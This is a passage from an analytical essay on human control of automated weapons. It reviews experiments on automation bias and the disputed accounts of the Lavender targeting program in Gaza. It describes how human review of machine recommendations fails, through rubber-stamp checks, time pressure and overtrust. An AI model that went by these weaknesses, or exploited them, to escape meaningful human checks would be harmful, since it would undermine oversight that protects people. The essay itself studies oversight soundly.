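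It is also doubtful that automation lowered a standard of human control that had once been high. In SAGE, which predates most of the systems Bode and Watts studied, the Weapons Director already depended on other people's labels and had little time to question them, and a mass raid would have overwhelmed the manual crews that preceded him. It is easier to defend a narrower version of their claim, that governments came to accept supervision as sufficient without ever testing whether it was.

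### Setting the limits beforehand

Defenders of automatic weapons reply that there is sometimes no alternative. A gun defending a ship against a sea-skimming missile may have only seconds to stop it. If a person had to deliberate over every shot, the crew would in effect have to accept the hit. Even under the campaigners' formula, human judgment must come in time, which can mean before the attack begins.

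On this view, people exercise control earlier, by deciding what the weapon may attack, testing it, and choosing where and for how long to switch it on. CNAS (2021) proposed seven principles along these lines to preserve human judgment and reduce unintended engagements while still using autonomous functions. The approach resembles Edwards's scheme from the 1960s, in which people made the important choices before the crisis.

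The Tornado case supports the reply. An engineer could have spent weeks narrowing Patriot's criteria to fit Iraq's weapons, as the British inquiry wanted, while the Patriot crew had only a minute to act. If people had exercised control well in advance, the two airmen would probably have lived, regardless of the crew's judgment that night.

But setting limits in advance works only if somebody can predict how the weapon will behave within them. A ship's gun over open water, firing at things that fly at it faster than any airliner, is among the most predictable weapons. A battery on a coalition's return route is much less predictable, and a drone searching a town is even less so. The deletions Brazil complained about therefore matter a great deal. The text that accepts indirect control no longer includes the words "reliability" and "predictability", although governments that want to exercise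 control through design and testing have the strongest reason to insist on both.

Someone must also be able to change the limits when the situation changes. SAGE operators had to wait months for a new program. An automatic defense needs at least one person who knows the assumptions behind its settings and can switch it off when those assumptions stop being true.

### Do people catch a computer's mistakes?

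Most rules still depend on an operator to catch some errors, and psychologists have tested for decades whether operators do. A person with automation bias may assume nothing is wrong because a machine gives no warning, or follow its wrong instruction even when other evidence contradicts it.

*Does automation bias decision-making?*, published by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in 1999, reports an experiment in which 80 students flew a simple simulated flight. Half had a computer aid that was usually, but not always, right. When the aid failed to point out an event, the students using it noticed the event about 59 percent of the time, compared with about 97 percent for students who relied on the gauges alone. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65 percent of the time, even though gauges they knew to be reliable contradicted it.

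Suppose a rule requires a person to approve each of an aid's recommendations, and 50 out of 1,000 are wrong. People who behaved like these students would catch about 17 or 18 of the 50. The human check would help, but a commander could not treat it as a guarantee, because most of the errors would get through.

In 1998, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had found something similar with airline pilots, whose errors are harder to dismiss than those of students with no flying experience. In a simulator, pilots received a false warning of an engine fire that the normal indicators didn't support, and they shut the engine down. Many later remembered a further sign of fire that had never appeared. If experts can misremember having checked, investigators who ask a crew whether it confirmed the target may get an honest but wrong answer.

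*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, reports the largest experiment on a military task. They surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy, then saw advice attributed to a human analyst or an AI system and could change their answer.

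People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this tendency was weaker among the most knowledgeable. Reliance also depended on how difficult the task was and how the researchers described the system's reliability.

This is useful evidence about training because it suggests that a short introductory course might move soldiers straight from distrust to overconfidence. But the sample represents the public, and nobody in it had trained for months on a weapon or risked killing an ally. Horowitz also led the Pentagon office that handled the 2023 revision of Directive 3000.09, so he had a stake in the subject, although the result doesn't make the policy look particularly good.

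A smaller study tested the decision to fire more directly. Colin Holbrook and colleagues, in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), had people in a laboratory and online play a drone operator who sees a rapid series of images marked as enemies or civilians. Each person then identified one of the images as enemy or civilian, heard a robot's opinion, and chose whether to fire. The robot's opinions were random. When it disagreed, people usually changed their answer, and their accuracy fell from about 70 percent to about 50, no better than guessing. The images were deliberately hard to remember, which gave people good reason to doubt their own answers, but a crew with poor information and one minute to decide is also in doubt.

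Some of the clearest recent trials with trained professionals are in medicine. In a 2025 study of automation bias in pathology, Emely Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 specialists to estimate the share of tumor cells in tissue images, first alone and then with AI advice. The advice improved their results overall, but in 7 percent of cases, wrong advice led them to abandon a correct estimate. Time pressure didn't make this more common, though it seemed to make the errors larger.

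Ihsan Qazi and colleagues, also in 2025, tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. The doctors worked through six written cases with advice from a language model. For half the doctors, the advice in three of the cases contained deliberate errors. These doctors scored about 73 percent overall, against about 85 percent for those who received sound advice. If their scores on the three clean cases were unaffected, they lost about 23 points on the flawed ones, roughly twice the overall gap.

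These doctors knew about AI's failings and could ignore its advice, but the advice still misled them. That is slightly at odds with Horowitz and Kahn's finding that knowledge eventually helps, though 20 hours may be only the "little knowledge" at which their curve peaks. The pathologists' 7 percent is more encouraging. It suggests that people who first commit to their own judgment, based on evidence they can read, keep to it fairly well. A weapons crew can rarely do this, because the computer's label is usually the first thing it sees.

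Evidence from medicine is an imperfect guide to air defense. An air defense crew may fear that a missile will hit them in the next minute, and they have been drilled to fire when a symbol appears. Doctors face neither pressure, so crews are probably more likely than doctors to follow bad advice.

### Lavender and the twenty-second check

The best-documented allegation about AI-assisted targeting concerns Lavender, a program the Israeli military used in Gaza after the Hamas attack of October 2023. Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026) distinguishes programs like Lavender, which help people identify targets, from weapons that attack by themselves. Under most definitions, a human was in the loop throughout.

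Both sides agree only that the Israeli military uses software to bring together intelligence about suspected members of armed groups, and that its officers use the results when they choose targets. All the more specific claims come from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who spoke to the journalist Yuval Abraham for +972 Magazine and Local Call in April 2024.

According to these officers, Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The army approved its wide use after staff checked a sample of several hundred names and found about 90 percent correct. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man, and described himself as a stamp of approval. The officers also said the army often struck low-ranking suspects at home and accepted the deaths of 15 or 20 civilians for each suspect.

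The military denied the central claim, saying it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one. It described the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said its output is not a list of people whom forces may attack. According to the military, analysts must independently examine each target and confirm that it meets international law and the military's own rules.

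Whether the officers who approved these targets were effectively in the loop depends heavily on which account is right. An analyst who opened the underlying intelligence on each person could see evidence independent of the program. The officers say the army didn't require this. If so, the reviewer saw only a name and the program's classification, much as the officers at McGuire saw a letter on a track.

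The task did not require the alleged speed of review. A Patriot crew has only a minute because a missile may be arriving, but a man asleep in his house can be investigated for an hour or a week. A 20-second review would therefore have been a choice about staffing and the number of targets. At that rate, one officer could have approved all 37,000 names in about 26 eight-hour shifts.

The reported check, confirming that a target was male, would have caught the program's errors only when it had marked a woman. If the 90 percent figure held for the whole list, about 3,700 people on it had no real connection to the groups, and most of them would presumably have passed the check. The officers had the authority to reject a name, but they described pressure from above to produce more targets.

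If the officers are right, the reviewers had authority but lacked the information and time to use it well. They may have had all three if the military is right. The two sides have opposite reasons to slant their accounts, and six officers can't describe every unit. Records of how long each reviewer took, what he opened and how many names he rejected would do much to settle the question, but the military has not made them public.
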